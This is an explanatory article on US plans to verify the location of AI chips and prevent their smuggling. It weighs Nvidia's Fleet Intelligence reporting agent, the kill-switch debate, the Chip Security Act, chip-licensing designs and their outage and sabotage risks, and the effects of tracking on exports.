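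Withholding software updates is probably a weaker threat. Chips keep running on old software, and someone with smuggled chips may be able to copy an update from a legitimate customer. Similarly, people kept using Nvidia's unlocked mining driver after the company withdrew it. Losing technical support and replacement parts would matter more to a large data centre, where some chips are always failing. But a buyer who expects to lose them can keep a few spare chips.

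A regulator would also have to decide how to treat honest companies with poor connections or strict security. If every gap in the reports led to a refusal to sell more chips, companies that keep servers offline to protect customers' data couldn't buy them. But if exemptions were easy to get, smugglers would apply for them too. Regular inspections might be a reasonable condition for an exemption, at least for sites with thousands of chips.

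### The argument about kill switches

A kill switch lets somebody else disable a device remotely. Critics of chip controls sometimes use the term for a command that turns a chip off, and sometimes for anything that could stop it working, including a licence that expires. Fleet Intelligence is not a kill switch in either sense, because its agent only reads data and customers install it themselves.

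Nvidia has opposed kill switches. When it introduced Fleet Intelligence, it said its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors (hidden ways into a system). Its chief security officer, David Reber, had argued in August 2025 that building such controls into chips would help hackers and hostile governments and damage trust in American technology. Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers doesn't contradict this position, because the company still isn't putting a kill switch in the chip.

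China's government objected from the buyer's side. Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reports that in late July 2025 it summoned Nvidia's representatives to discuss American plans for location tracking and other alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. A reader commenting on Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) argued that in a Chinese server farm that blocked remote connections, a remote shutdown feature would either do nothing or disable the chip entirely.

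The first possibility wouldn't help the United States much, and the second would give Chinese buyers a strong reason to avoid the chips, because a company that had bought them legally might still depend on American permission to use them. Nvidia has denied the accusation about existing chips, but buyers could still worry about what a future law might require.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that location verification would only confirm a chip's approximate region and wouldn't create a kill switch or a backdoor. They also argue that it would collect far less data than companies already gather. Data-centre operators routinely track each GPU's power use and temperature, which can reveal when a company is training a model. This comparison is a good response to the claim that a rough location is unusually intrusive, but it is less convincing to people who worry about who receives the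 data, since a company may be happy to share its power readings with Nvidia but not with the US government.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia had publicly claimed in 2025 that it couldn't track its products after selling them, Reuters reported.

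Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, gives a different account of Nvidia's view. He told MIT Technology Review that in technical discussions, Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the proposal with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

The bill requires only methods that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law, so if the industry could show that electronic tracking wasn't feasible, the Commerce Department would have a reason to settle for inspections. Foster's story is second-hand, but Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence is now better evidence that at least some remote tracking is feasible. The claim that tracking is "untested" is harder to dismiss, because collecting reports from 100,000 GPUs whose owners chose to send them doesn't show how the system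 would perform against owners who want to cheat.

Foster plans to go further with a bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. Somebody would have to verify the licence before a chip could connect. If a chip needed a licence only to join a network outside the building, an isolated data centre could ignore the rule. If it needed one to do any work, a chip whose licence could not be verified would not run, and the arguments about kill switches would apply much more directly.

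### Outages, sabotage and lost sales

Large companies' servers sometimes fail. In November 2026 an outage, which Microsoft said wasn't a cyberattack, disrupted Outlook, Teams and Copilot worldwide and forced some traders to do business by phone and fax. If Nvidia's reporting service had a similar failure, every customer would have a gap in its records, but no chip would stop working. The main risk would be that a smuggler could move chips during the outage, when nobody could tell which missing reports were suspicious.

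A licensing service would need to be more reliable. A cloud company that rents out 10,000 chips at $3 an hour each would lose up to $720,000 for every day they couldn't run. Petrie's multi-day licences and hand delivery should cover most technical failures if chips renew early, but neither would help if the issuer couldn't sign licences for weeks.

How an attacker could sabotage AI chips depends on how the chips are designed to shut down. If a chip shuts down when it receives a signed command, someone who steals the signing key can disable a great many chips at once. A chip that needs regular approvals has no such command to forge. A thief with the issuer's key could approve smuggled chips, but to disable legitimate ones an attacker would have to block approvals until the existing ones expired or find a flaw in the circuits that stop the chip. Such a flaw might be impossible to repair in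 chips already in use.

Neither design protects customers if the issuer refuses them. Ukraine's army had registered its Starlink terminals properly and still lost part of the service overnight. Governments that rely on American chips might reasonably fear something similar. To reduce that risk, a chip could accept approvals from any of several issuers in different countries. A customer refused by one issuer could then turn to another, but a smuggler would only have to deceive the least careful issuer.

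The industry's main commercial fear is that tracking will reduce its exports. China alone provided $17 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025, or 13% of the total. Rudometkin said honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance, and that the US rules risked "vilifying an entire region". He didn't yet know whether the rules would slow his sales.

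Some companies argue that tracking chips would increase exports. GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis wrote to congressional leaders in support of a bill to prevent AI chip smuggling, according to an NBC report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). They said better verification would bring faster export approvals, new markets and larger contracts. All three develop location technology and would profit from the bill, as their letter acknowledged.

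Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably depends on what the government offers in return. If officials approve exports to Malaysia more quickly when the buyer reports its chips' locations, a company like Rudometkin's could gain sales. If they add reporting to the existing checks without approving exports faster, the company will only have higher costs. Chips that a licence could stop would be harder to sell in either case, because somebody else could later prevent the buyer from using hardware it had paid for.
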